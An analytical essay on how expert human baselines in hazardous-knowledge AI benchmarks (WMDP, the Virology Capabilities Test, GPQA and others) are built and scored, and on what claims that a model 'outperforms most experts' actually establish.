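# Expert baselines in hazardous-knowledge tests: narrow expertise and what "outperforms most experts" establishes

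## What an expert baseline is and why tests of dangerous knowledge use one

A hazardous-knowledge test uses questions or tasks to find out whether an AI system knows things that could help someone cause mass harm. Most of these tests cover biology (especially virology), chemistry or computer security. An expert baseline is the score that a group of human specialists got on the same questions, which evaluators compare with the model's score. When a developer says its system beats most virologists, the claim depends on both scores, and the virologists' score deserves at least as much scrutiny as the model's.

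AI companies run these tests partly because they have promised to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes the tests as a key part of the companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers usually publish the results in a "model card" or "system card", a document released alongside a new model.

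Virology gets the most attention because the skill is both scarce and "dual-use": the same knowledge serves vaccine research and weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on a new virology test, puts the argument in numbers. A few hundred virologists have come out of the top programmes, and none of them has felt inclined to start a pandemic. A chatbot with their skills would put those skills within reach of hundreds of millions of people. (Laboratories, materials and manual skill still stand between knowledge and a weapon, and how much they hold people back is a matter of dispute.)

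Developers weigh the fields differently. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI gives biological weapons priority because it says they could do harm on the largest scale. It doesn't test radiological or nuclear knowledge, since governments restrict the information and the raw materials are hard to get. Computer security is harder to test for dangerous knowledge because, as xAI notes, few of its topics are purely offensive, so a test of cyber knowledge largely measures what defenders need as well.

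### Proxies for dangerous work

An evaluator cannot just publish questions about building a weapon, because they would help someone build one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024; WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) therefore tests knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some questions cover published research that comes before the dangerous step. Some chemistry questions sit near the boundary of a sensitive topic without crossing it, and the computer security questions cover single components of an attack. Two extra specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

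Li and colleagues were able to test, in part, whether such proxies track the real thing. They had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and they gave these to two language models. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers had removed much of its biological knowledge. That is decent evidence that the public questions stand in for the private ones, though it covers only two models. The private questions were still only questions, so the result doesn't show whether a person who knew the right answers could do the work.

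Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the right sequence of steps. Ho and Berg (2025) reached the same view in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* after reviewing the biological tests of eight AI companies. They considered failure on a benchmark reassuring but success "highly ambiguous".

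### Recall, troubleshooting, protocols and hands-on tasks

The simplest format tests recall. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, many about facts in open-access papers. Ho and Berg think the questions often resemble a science quiz.

Troubleshooting questions try to get closer to the bench. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes the usual form, which he and his colleagues use at SecureBio, an organisation that builds biological tests for AI systems. The evaluator describes an experiment that has gone wrong, supplies the necessary details, and asks which factors matter and which should change. A harmless question of this type, invented here from an ordinary teaching laboratory, might run as follows:

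> A student sorts DNA fragments by size, using an electric current to pull them through a slab of gel. She sets the voltage very high to finish sooner. Fragments in the middle lanes travel further than identical fragments in the outer lanes, so each row comes out curved. Which change is most likely to help: loading more DNA, lowering the voltage, staining the gel for longer, or adding more dye to the samples?

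If a test question asks how to fix DNA bands that curve across a gel, the answer is to lower the voltage. A strong current heats the middle of the gel more than the edges, and DNA moves faster where the gel is warmer. Someone who runs gels every week recognizes the curve on sight, but a biologist with the same degree who has spent ten years on computer models of fisheries may have to guess.

Troubleshooting tests differ widely in where their faults come from. For ProtocolQA, a set of questions about general laboratory procedures, the writers planted errors in published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors closely resemble real ones, and they add that an attacker could look up the correct version. Some evaluators drop the answer options. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes an open-ended variant in which the model must name the most important mistake in a protocol.

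In a third format, the model writes the protocol itself. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade the results. They found that a language model could supply relevant instructions, but they wanted a more rigorous study of the grader before drawing firm conclusions.

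Tests of computer security skills can be more direct, because the whole task can take place on a computer. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the organisers hide a string of text inside a deliberately flawed practice system, and the solver has to break in and retrieve it. CyBench, a collection of 40 such tasks, gives the model tools to carry them out. xAI reports that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without hints. Biology tests have begun to use a similar approach. Cai describes tasks in which a model writes working scripts for laboratory jobs, and he and his colleagues have tried some of the resulting protocols in a laboratory.

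### Why a score needs people beside it

AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a biology test, and that its o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, a harder test of reasoning about laboratory protocols. Human experts averaged 79% on the first test and 38% on the second. Although the models' scores are 44 points apart, each model scored slightly below the average expert.

A percentage score on its own mostly reflects how hard the questions are. Comparing it with a human score on the same questions corrects for that, provided the reader knows which humans took the test.

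Evaluators compare models with experts because of how safety policies describe the danger. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, in Ho and Berg's paraphrase, is for models that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (Anthropic activated the protections for this level with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out the risk.) Such policies focus on novices, who lack roughly what experts have, so evaluators who want to know whether a model could fill that gap start by checking whether it knows as much as an expert. The direct measure would be "uplift", which is how much access to the model improves a person's performance compared with, say, an internet search. Measuring uplift requires an experiment with human participants, whereas evaluators can run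 a question set on every new model in an afternoon.

Neither "novice" nor "expert" has a settled meaning. For one uplift experiment, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for language models, recruited two groups of non-experts: people with a background in science or engineering who could program in Python, and people from the humanities. Both groups counted as novices, though they might perform quite differently on a question about viral DNA. "Expert" covers an even wider range. It may mean anyone with a doctorate in biology, or someone who has worked for years with the specific method in the question. AI Frontiers criticizes some companies for now setting the standard so high that a working virologist capable of doing serious harm would fall below it and count as no cause for concern.

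Baseliners are the people an evaluator recruits to answer the test questions, and there are two main ways to divide the questions among them. In a matched baseline, each person answers only questions that fit their niche, meaning the methods, organisms or systems they have worked with first-hand. In a broad baseline, people answer questions from the whole field, whatever their niche.

MBCT, a molecular biology test with 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, has a matched baseline, meaning that each expert answered only a subset of questions suited to their expertise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an AI model called Beam, SecureBio puts the median biologist below 33% on these subsets. The same people would probably do worse on all 200 questions. The model takes the whole test whichever baseline is used. A matched baseline therefore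 compares it with specialists working within their specialties, while a broad one compares it with a typical holder of the credential, who is often answering questions outside their specialty. "Better than the experts" can refer to either comparison.

In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe who the baseliners were, how evaluators recruited them and elicited their performance, and how the baseliners' version of the test differed from the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues point to model reports that claim performance "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise.

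### WMDP and its 60% baseline

WMDP shows how a baseline can be cited elsewhere without its description. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 questions (1,520 in biology, 2,225 in computer security and 412 in chemistry) at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues wanted to measure "unlearning", the deliberate removal of hazardous knowledge from a model, so the reference points in their experiments were random guessing, at 25%, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which they treated as an upper bound.

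The human figure appears a year later in an AI Frontiers commentary, which reports that experts score 60% on WMDP and OpenAI's o1 scores about 87%. Although one of its authors advised on WMDP, the commentary does not identify the experts or report how many there were, whether they could search the internet, or which of the test's three parts they took. Ho and Berg plot human baselines in their comparison of biological tests and credit the WMDP data to other reports. xAI reports expert scores alongside Grok 4's results for two other biology tests, but not for WMDP.

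Later models score well above the 60%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model of that name, includes results for several models whose weights anyone can download, and even these score 78% to 86% on the biology part.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 44.2% | 42.9% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% | Li and colleagues |
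| Grok 4 | 87% | 83% | 79% | xAI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | – | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | – | xAI |

(The rows are not strictly comparable. Later versions of the test have 1,273 biology questions and 408 in chemistry.)

The top row is surprising because Zephyr-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial systems of its day. If the 60% applies to the biology questions, Zephyr-7B had already beaten the experts in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If it applies to chemistry or computer security, even GPT-4 had not beaten them.

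Zephyr-7B may have scored well because the test asked about published facts and the model had processed the publications. That is more likely than that it understood biological weapons better than a biosecurity specialist. Li and colleagues warned that memorised facts may weigh especially heavily in the biology questions, since the source papers were probably in the models' training data. Or perhaps the experts specialised in something other than what the questions covered. Without a description of the expert group, readers cannot choose between these explanations, so o1's 27-point lead over the experts establishes very little.

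### Harder questions and lower human scores

One remedy is to write harder questions, which leave some room to measure improvement. Li and colleagues had suggested questions that are difficult to look up, and contributors to the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, drew many of theirs from niche problems in their own experiments. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many existing tasks no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Yet models have overtaken people on harder questions too. SecureBio describes one pre-release model as "exceeding all expert human scores" on its static question sets, which call for answers rather than actions.

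Even experts score low on these tests. On the virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, which Ho and Berg cite as a sign of the test's difficulty. On another SecureBio test, WCB, a score of 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with PhD-level training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

People with doctorates in the field get most of their peers' questions wrong, so a model that scores 40% on such a test does much better than they do while still failing most of it. A developer could report that the model outperformed experts under any of several explanations. Each question may be so specialized that no single expert can answer many of them, in which case the model's advantage may be mainly breadth. The experts may have rushed, or the scoring may have given no credit for partly correct answers, making the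 baseline lower than the word "expert" suggests. Or the model may be better at solving laboratory problems than the people who face them every day.

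## How narrow expert knowledge is

When a test report describes its baseliners as experts, it usually means that they hold a credential, such as a doctorate or a professional licence. Readers tend to assume more, perhaps general competence in a field (the ability to design a sound experiment or spot a bad one anywhere within it) or first-hand experience in a niche. A virologist can have the doctorate and the general competence and still never have grown the virus in the question. A recruiter can check a doctorate in a minute, but to learn about someone's niche they have to ask what that person has done at the bench.

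If a doctorate predicted success on any question from the field, an expert average of 22% could only mean that the experts were careless or the questions were bad. Researchers in medical education began testing a very similar assumption about fifty years ago, and many hoped it was true.

### One case barely predicts the next

In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University looked for the general skill that makes a good diagnostician. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that both groups watched experienced clinicians and students examine "standardised patients", people trained to present the same case each time. The Michigan State doctors thought aloud, while the McMaster doctors watched a video of themselves afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. Everyone used much the same method. Within minutes they formed several possible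 diagnoses, then gathered information to rule each one in or out. The experienced clinicians formed better hypotheses than the students, but they didn't form more of them or reach them faster.

The quality of the doctors' hypotheses depended on the case. Success on one problem correlated with success on another at only about 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein, who published the Michigan State work with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka as *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), called this "content specificity". If doctors solve half of all cases and the correlation is 0.2, a doctor who solved the first case has a 60% chance of solving the second, compared with 40% for a doctor who missed the first.

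Examiners who used paper simulations had the same problem. The learner read a patient's complaint, then chose each next step and earned or lost marks for it. According to *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, a 2019 review, scores on different patients correlated at about 0.1 to 0.2. By 1985 the assessment specialist Christine McGuire was complaining of a "mind-numbing torrent of studies" that all reported the same thing (quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*).

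Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that performance on one case failed to predict performance on another even within a single specialty. *Clinical Reasoning*, a 2016 article, reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis. Matching questions to experts' specialties should help expert baselines but may not fully fix them, because some of the variation seems to exist within any niche an evaluator could name.

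Research on clinical diagnosis suggests why knowledge is this patchy. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, argue that diagnostic accuracy depends less on a doctor's strategy than on mastery of the particular domain. Experienced doctors mostly recognize familiar cases and fall back on deliberate hypothesis testing when a case is hard for them, and different doctors may find different cases hard. Norman draws a parallel with chess, where by one estimate a master remembers 50,000 positions. Someone who runs gels every week similarly remembers many that failed.

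None of this makes doctors bad at their jobs. Elstein and Schwarz think expert clinical reasoning is very likely right in the majority of cases. Nor does it make long tests useless, because luck with particular cases averages out. The standard Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly. If *k* problems correlate with one another at *r* on average, the total score has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

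where reliability is the correlation one would expect between scores on two such tests. A reliability of 0.8 takes about 10 problems if *r* is 0.3, 16 if it is 0.2, and 36 if it is 0.1. A test with 200 questions can therefore rank people quite dependably by how much of the field they know. Their ranks say little about which of them can answer a given question about a given virus.

### Specialists on a neighbour's case

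Another way to test the premise is to give specialists a problem from another specialty. In *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization in Diagnostic Explanation*, Patel, Arocha and Groen asked cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons to explain cases from inside and outside their domains, then mapped each explanation as a network of linked ideas. The doctors interpreted each case through the parts that were familiar to them. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) describes a larger experiment of this kind, in which 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They tended to "pull" cases towards their own subspecialty.

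A specialist baseliner may confidently pick the option that would have been correct in their own laboratory. Wrong answers of this kind aren't random, and on a multiple-choice test they could push a score below what guessing would earn.

Joseph and Patel studied where experts' reasoning breaks down outside their specialty. They asked four endocrinologists and four cardiologists to think aloud while working through an endocrinology case. The groups did not differ significantly in identifying the important details, and both came up with accurate hypotheses. But the endocrinologists reached theirs early and spent the remaining time confirming them, while the cardiologists couldn't rule out the alternatives. Elstein, Kleinmuntz and colleagues later re-analysed the recordings with their own coding schemes and also found that the endocrinologists did more to connect the case findings to possible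 diagnoses.

The evidence is thin, with only eight doctors and one case, but it is relevant to multiple-choice tests. The answer options supply the hypotheses, so the expert's remaining task is to eliminate the wrong ones, which the cardiologists failed to do. A specialist from a neighbouring subfield could discuss the problem sensibly and still score no point.

### What carries over from one niche to another

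*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) found that general competence exists, though the medical studies might suggest that it hardly does. The study's design comes close to separating credentials, general competence and niche expertise.

The participants were four psychology professors who studied memory, six who worked in social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of professors had similar credentials. They had held their doctorates for an average of 17.5 and 13 years and had published an average of 41 and 36 journal articles, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory, while the other professors averaged 1.5.

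All participants had up to 40 minutes to find out why people remember material better when they spread out their practice. Schunn and Anderson supplied two candidate theories and a computer program that returned realistic results for any experiment a participant designed. They scored ten general skills, such as designing experiments that bear on the theories and not mistaking noise for an effect, and three skills specific to memory research. One of the three was knowing to vary the type of memory test, because many memory effects appear on only some types.

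Both groups of professors did equally well on the general skills, and far better than the undergraduates. The memory researchers did far better than everyone else on the memory skills, where the other professors did no better than the undergraduates. All four memory researchers worked out that one of the theories was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did.

So a doctorate does give people some skills that transfer beyond their specialty, but how much those skills would help on a hazardous-knowledge test is unclear. Schunn and Anderson's groups were tiny, and they deliberately chose a jargon-free problem that no memory expert had solved. Someone writing a troubleshooting question wants nearly the opposite, a problem with a known answer that depends on practical detail. Schunn and Anderson suggest that people can solve familiar kinds of problem by recognition, whereas new discoveries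 require more general skill.

An earlier experiment they summarise is closer to laboratory work. In 1993 Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors from other areas of psychology worked as systematically as specialists in sensory psychology, but other sensory psychologists judged the non-specialists' designs to be much worse. Those designs were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

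General competence may also stop at the border of the field. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked four groups how they would raise Soviet crop production. Political scientists who did not study the Soviet Union approached the problem much as the Soviet specialists did, although they gave shorter arguments for their solutions. Professors of chemistry performed like undergraduates. (They may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them.)

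### GPQA and its two groups of PhDs

The best-known comparison of this kind on questions written for AI systems comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Its main set has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards them. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and another specialist tried the revised version. Finally, three outsiders with the same level of training in one of the other fields attempted it. They could search the web freely but could not use AI chatbots, and they spent more than half an hour on a question on average.

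Specialists in the field scored 65%. Outsiders with doctorates in other sciences scored 34% after half an hour of searching, about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

Rein and colleagues also give a figure of 74% for the specialists, which does not count as errors the answers that specialists recognized as clear mistakes after reading the question writer's answer and explanation. People sometimes quote it as the specialists' score, but it is best read as a check on the questions, because a specialist who admits a clear mistake is confirming the answer key. In the remaining 26% of cases, the specialist may have lacked the knowledge, or the question or the key may have been faulty. The 65% is the appropriate figure for comparing a model with unaided human performance.

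The 31-point gap probably overstates how much less people with PhDs know outside their own field. Rein and colleagues paid writers bonuses for questions that specialists answered correctly and outsiders got wrong, which gave the writers a reason to look for questions with a wide gap. The groups also came from different sciences, so the result does not measure how well a specialist in one area of biology answers questions from another.

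GPT-4 scored 39%, 26 points below the specialists. In 2023 OpenAI could still truthfully have said that its model outperformed people with PhDs on PhD-level science questions, because it beat the outsiders. By the end of 2025 developers were reporting scores above 90% for their leading models, usually on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Those scores are well above the specialists' 65%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions from those that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had missed, so the subset contains fewer flawed questions than the full test.

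### A model that beats every expert and loses to each

Narrow knowledge affects comparisons between a person and a model because an expert who knows one niche well can still score low on a broad test. For example, a test might have 200 questions spread evenly over ten niches and be taken by one expert from each. If every expert correctly answers 70% of the questions in their own niche and 20% of the rest, each gets 14 of the 20 questions in their niche and 36 of the other 180, for a total of 50, or 25%. This example assumes a format in which guessing earns little, since 20% would be worse than guessing on a four-option test.

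Now give the test to a model that scores 45% in every niche. It gets 90 questions right.

| Claim about the model | Figures | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It outscores every expert on the whole test | 45% against 25% | Yes |
| It outscores each expert on questions outside that expert's niche | 45% against 20% | Yes |
| It outscores each expert within that expert's niche | 45% against 70% | No |
| It outscores the ten experts working as a team, with each question going to the right person | 45% against 70% | No |
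| It answers most of the questions correctly | 45% | No |

A developer could truthfully write that this model "outperforms all ten experts", but a reader would be wrong to conclude that it knows more about any of the ten viruses than the expert who studies that virus.

A model that scored 26% in every niche would also beat every expert on the whole test, even though its score in each niche would be little more than a third of the specialist's. An expert would match the 45% model only if questions from the expert's own niche made up half the test. If *s* is the niche's share of the questions, the expert's overall score is 0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which equals 0.45 when *s* is 0.5.

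Real models may not follow this pattern. A model that scored 75% in every niche would also beat the specialists in their own niches, which is a much more serious result. But "outperforms every expert on the test" would be equally true of the 26%, 45% and 75% models. Distinguishing them requires scores broken down by niche, or a matched baseline such as the one SecureBio and its partners built for virology.

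### Why pooling authors lowers everyone's score

An evaluator who wants a broad test usually recruits many authors. Each one contributes problems from their own lab work, since those are the problems they know to be hard and can answer with confidence. Contributors to the Virology Capabilities Test largely worked this way. The resulting test covers a good sample of the field's practical knowledge, but hardly anyone in the field can do well on it, including the people who wrote it.

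Under the formula above, each expert in the example would score 30% on a test with five niches of equal size, 25% with ten, 22.5% with 20 and 21% with 50. As the number of niches grows, each expert's score approaches what they would score on questions outside their own niche. The model still scores 45%, so its lead widens from 15 points to 24, although neither the model nor the experts have changed.

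Evaluators can make this worse by removing easy questions. Suppose that half of the 200 questions cover knowledge common to the field, and every expert answers 90% of them correctly. The other half come from the ten authors' own lab work, ten questions each. An expert would correctly answer 90 of the common questions, 7 of the 10 from their own area of lab work, and 18 of the other 90, for a score of 57.5%. The evaluator then removes the common questions because models already do well on them, which leaves little room to measure improvement. On the remaining 100 questions, the same expert scores 25%.

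## How scoring rules and answer keys lower expert scores

Specialists may score low even on questions from their own niche because of how evaluators mark the answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions picked to suit them. Each question asks for several judgments, and the virologist earns the point only if all of them exactly match an answer that a few other virologists had agreed on. The average therefore doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about their own work almost four times in five.

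### One mistake costs the whole question

Under multi-select scoring, each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick every true statement and no false one. The virology test uses lists of four to ten statements, as do two related SecureBio tests, MBCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all questions carry equal weight and nobody gets partial credit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the same format for the experts, so people and models are scored by the same rule.

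The gel question from the teaching laboratory could become a multi-select question like this:

> A student's DNA bands curve because the middle of the gel is hotter than its edges. Which of these changes would straighten them? (1) Lower the voltage. (2) Chill the salt solution around the gel. (3) Load more DNA. (4) Stain the gel for longer. (5) Add more dye to the samples.

The answer key would list statements 1 and 2. A technician who has always solved the problem by turning down the voltage, and ticks only that, scores zero, the same as a student who ticks 4 and 5. An empty box counts as judging the statement false, so an expert who ticks only what they are sure of gets no credit for caution.

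Simple arithmetic shows how hard this rule is. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all *n* statements right is *p* to the power *n*. The accuracy per statement is therefore the *n*th root of the score. The table gives this accuracy for scores of 22%, roughly the virologists' average, and 44%, roughly what OpenAI's o3 scored on the whole test.

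| Statements in the list | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 22% | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 44% | Score from tossing a coin for each statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 81% | 6% |
| 5 | 74% | 85% | 3% |
| 7 | 81% | 89% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% | 0.1% |

With five statements, someone who scores 22% judges about three in four of them correctly. The model's score is twice as high, but its accuracy per statement is only 11 percentage points higher. Under these simple assumptions, the rule makes the lead look larger but cannot change who is ahead, because higher accuracy per statement always produces a higher score.

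The independence assumption matters a great deal. Statements under one question concern the same experiment, so a person who misreads the experiment will probably get several of them wrong together. With five statements per question, an expert who fully understands 19% of the questions and guesses at random on every statement in the rest also scores 22%, but judges only 60% of the statements correctly. An expert with the same score who makes exactly one mistake in every question they fail judges 84% of the statements correctly.

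The ranking can also change when test-takers make different patterns of mistakes. A model that either got every statement in a question right or guessed at random would score 44% while getting only 71% of the statements right overall. That is twice the score of the expert with the single slips, even though the model would get more statements wrong.

Accuracy per statement can also overstate the knowledge of people who know very little. If two of seven statements are true, someone who ticks nothing judges 71% of them correctly but earns no points. So the virologists' score of 22% doesn't imply that they knew almost nothing, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that they knew three-quarters of what they were asked.

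### What partial credit adds

Evaluators could settle much of this by publishing how far each wrong answer was from the key. One measure is edit distance, which here means the number of boxes a person would have to tick or untick to correct their answer. The technician in the gel example has a distance of 1, and the student who ticked 4 and 5 has a distance of 4. Average distances for experts and models would show whether the experts mostly made single slips or misunderstood the problem.

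LifeSciBench, a set of 750 life-science research tasks that OpenAI released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters, though it isn't a hazardous-knowledge test. An automated grader marks each free-response answer against about 25 criteria, each worth some points. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues report the average share of points a model earns and the share of tasks on which it reaches a pass mark of 70%.

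GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. Grok 4.3 earned 39.9% of the points and passed 13.0%. On the same answers, GPT-Rosalind therefore looks about 1.4 times as good as Grok 4.3 by points and 2.8 times as good by passes. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points while passing less than a fifth of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) also reports a pass rate of 14.8% on tasks that ask for a number, and says stricter grading of exact answers may account for some of the gap.

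These are models' scores, and human answers may not follow the same pattern. But the scores show that an all-or-nothing threshold can give no credit for a lot of partly correct work and nearly double the ratio between two test-takers' scores.

There is a decent case for the strict rule. It almost eliminates lucky guesses. A laboratory procedure with one wrong step may also fail completely, so credit for being nearly right could overstate practical ability. (At the bench, though, a virologist who gets something wrong usually finds out and tries again.)

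Multi-select scoring can't explain every low expert score, because biologists also score low on SecureBio's WCB test, which has no lists of statements. People write their own answers, and for Beam's results, three language models decided by majority vote whether each answer was correct. The graders use a list of required content and relevant errors, so an incomplete answer may still fail.

### Whose answer counts as correct

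In multiple-choice arithmetic the key is simply true. In laboratory troubleshooting somebody has to decide what goes into it.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the virology test was written. A virologist wrote each question and its answer, and other experts then reviewed and edited them. Neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and 322 of more than 500 remained. Each answer key represents "a few virologists' consensus" on how to solve the problem.

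That procedure is reasonable, and probably better than what most tests use. But a few virologists can agree on an answer that other competent virologists would dispute. One laboratory may always change the temperature first and another the concentration, and both may get good results. An expert from the second laboratory could lose points on a test written in the first for using a method that works.

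Such disputes lower scores more under multi-select scoring, where one disagreement with the key makes the whole answer wrong. A virologist who makes no mistakes but disputes 5% of the statements in the key, always for a defensible reason, would score 77% with five statements per question, 70% with seven and 60% with ten. If the virologist disputes 10%, the scores fall to 59%, 48% and 35%.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the gap disagreement with the key can explain. An expert who scores 22% on lists of seven statements differs from the key on about 19% of them. If 5 of those 19 points were defensible disagreements, counting them as correct would raise the score to about 34%, still below o3's 44%.

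SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying what experts agree on, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It suggests that the models have learned something like an average of the field's opinions from their training data. If so, part of the models' lead comes from predicting the majority view, and an expert's minority view may work equally well in practice. This only partly reduces the concern about danger, because the majority view of virologists is still good advice for a novice.

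### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Disputed answer keys are a known problem in tests that specialists write. The best-known audit is of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues included it among the eight sets of tasks in their experiment on biological uplift, though it wasn't designed to measure dangerous knowledge. To build the test, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) offered contributors a pool of prize money, kept a question only if leading models failed it, and had each question reviewed one to three times.

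In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the check covered 321 text-only questions and used both a FutureHouse literature agent and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

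The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure in its title, equal to about 93 questions. The article also reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

The test's makers had expected some errors. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, had offered a bounty for reports of major errors in the questions or answers, and said it was cleaning the set. After FutureHouse's audit, the makers ran their own check, and in September 2025 they added a figure of 18% to their paper.

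Both figures are imperfect measures of how many answers in the key are wrong. FutureHouse's figure relies on published papers, which can be mistaken or may describe slightly different conditions. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its literature agent could do, while the test's makers had an interest in a low figure. Yet even 18% is a lot for a test whose scores people cite to the nearest percentage point, and the 11-point difference between the figures shows how hard it is to say when an expert's answer is wrong.

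Ríos attributes the errors largely to how the makers selected questions. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and that models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The makers discard every question where the models' answer matches the key. This leaves 190 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, assuming the models never match a wrong key. Selection alone has raised the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Prize money adds to the problem, because a contributor who submits a wrong key appears to have stumped the models.

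This filter makes it unwise to apply the 29% to virology. SecureBio screened its questions against non-experts with a search engine, and had other experts review and edit them. A milder version of the problem could remain, because a non-expert who finds the correct answer to a question with a faulty key will appear to have failed it. (A version of the virology test from July 2026 has 279 questions where the original had 322, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence of bad keys.)

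Even a 29% error rate would explain only a small part of the experts' low scores. If nobody earned a point on the faulty questions, an expert with 22% overall would have scored 31% on the rest. A model with 44% would have scored 62%, so its lead would grow from 22 points to 31. Plain errors in the key lower everyone's scores, and they favor the model over the expert only on questions where the model makes the same mistake as the key and the expert doesn't.

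### Does agreement make a key true?

While testing models on virology, SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. These cases led it to ask how evaluators can measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

When several models consistently disagree with the answer key, the disagreement is worth investigating, but the models may all be wrong. Developers train them on much of the same text, so their errors are not independent, and a common mistake in the literature could lead all of them to the same wrong answer. Evaluators could give the disputed questions to new specialists who have seen neither the key nor the models' answers or, where the question is harmless, test the answer by experiment.

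LifeSciBench takes a newer and stricter approach to the answer key. Its 173 authors all had doctorates and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and reviewers had to base it on either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists in the field. OpenAI then asked 453 other reviewers to rate the tasks. Of these, 96.5% agreed that the tasks rested on appropriate evidence or expert consensus, but only 77.1% agreed strongly, the lowest figure among the four qualities they rated. These reviewers did not attempt the tasks, so their ratings don't show how many a working scientist would pass.

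The protection a 90% rule gives depends on how many people vote. With fewer than ten voters, the rule requires unanimity, which is easy to reach in a small group. If 30% of a field would reject an answer, two randomly chosen reviewers will both accept it 49% of the time. Five reviewers will all accept it 17% of the time, and at least nine out of ten will accept it 15% of the time. Reviewers who can see the proposed answer may also accept one they would never have reached on their own. LifeSciBench sets no limit on revisions, so authors can repair unclear tasks, but a doubtful task also gets more chances to pass.

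Polling more experts would measure agreement more accurately, but experts can agree on a wrong answer. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although the correct number is 46. A question with 48 as its answer would easily have passed a 90% agreement rule.

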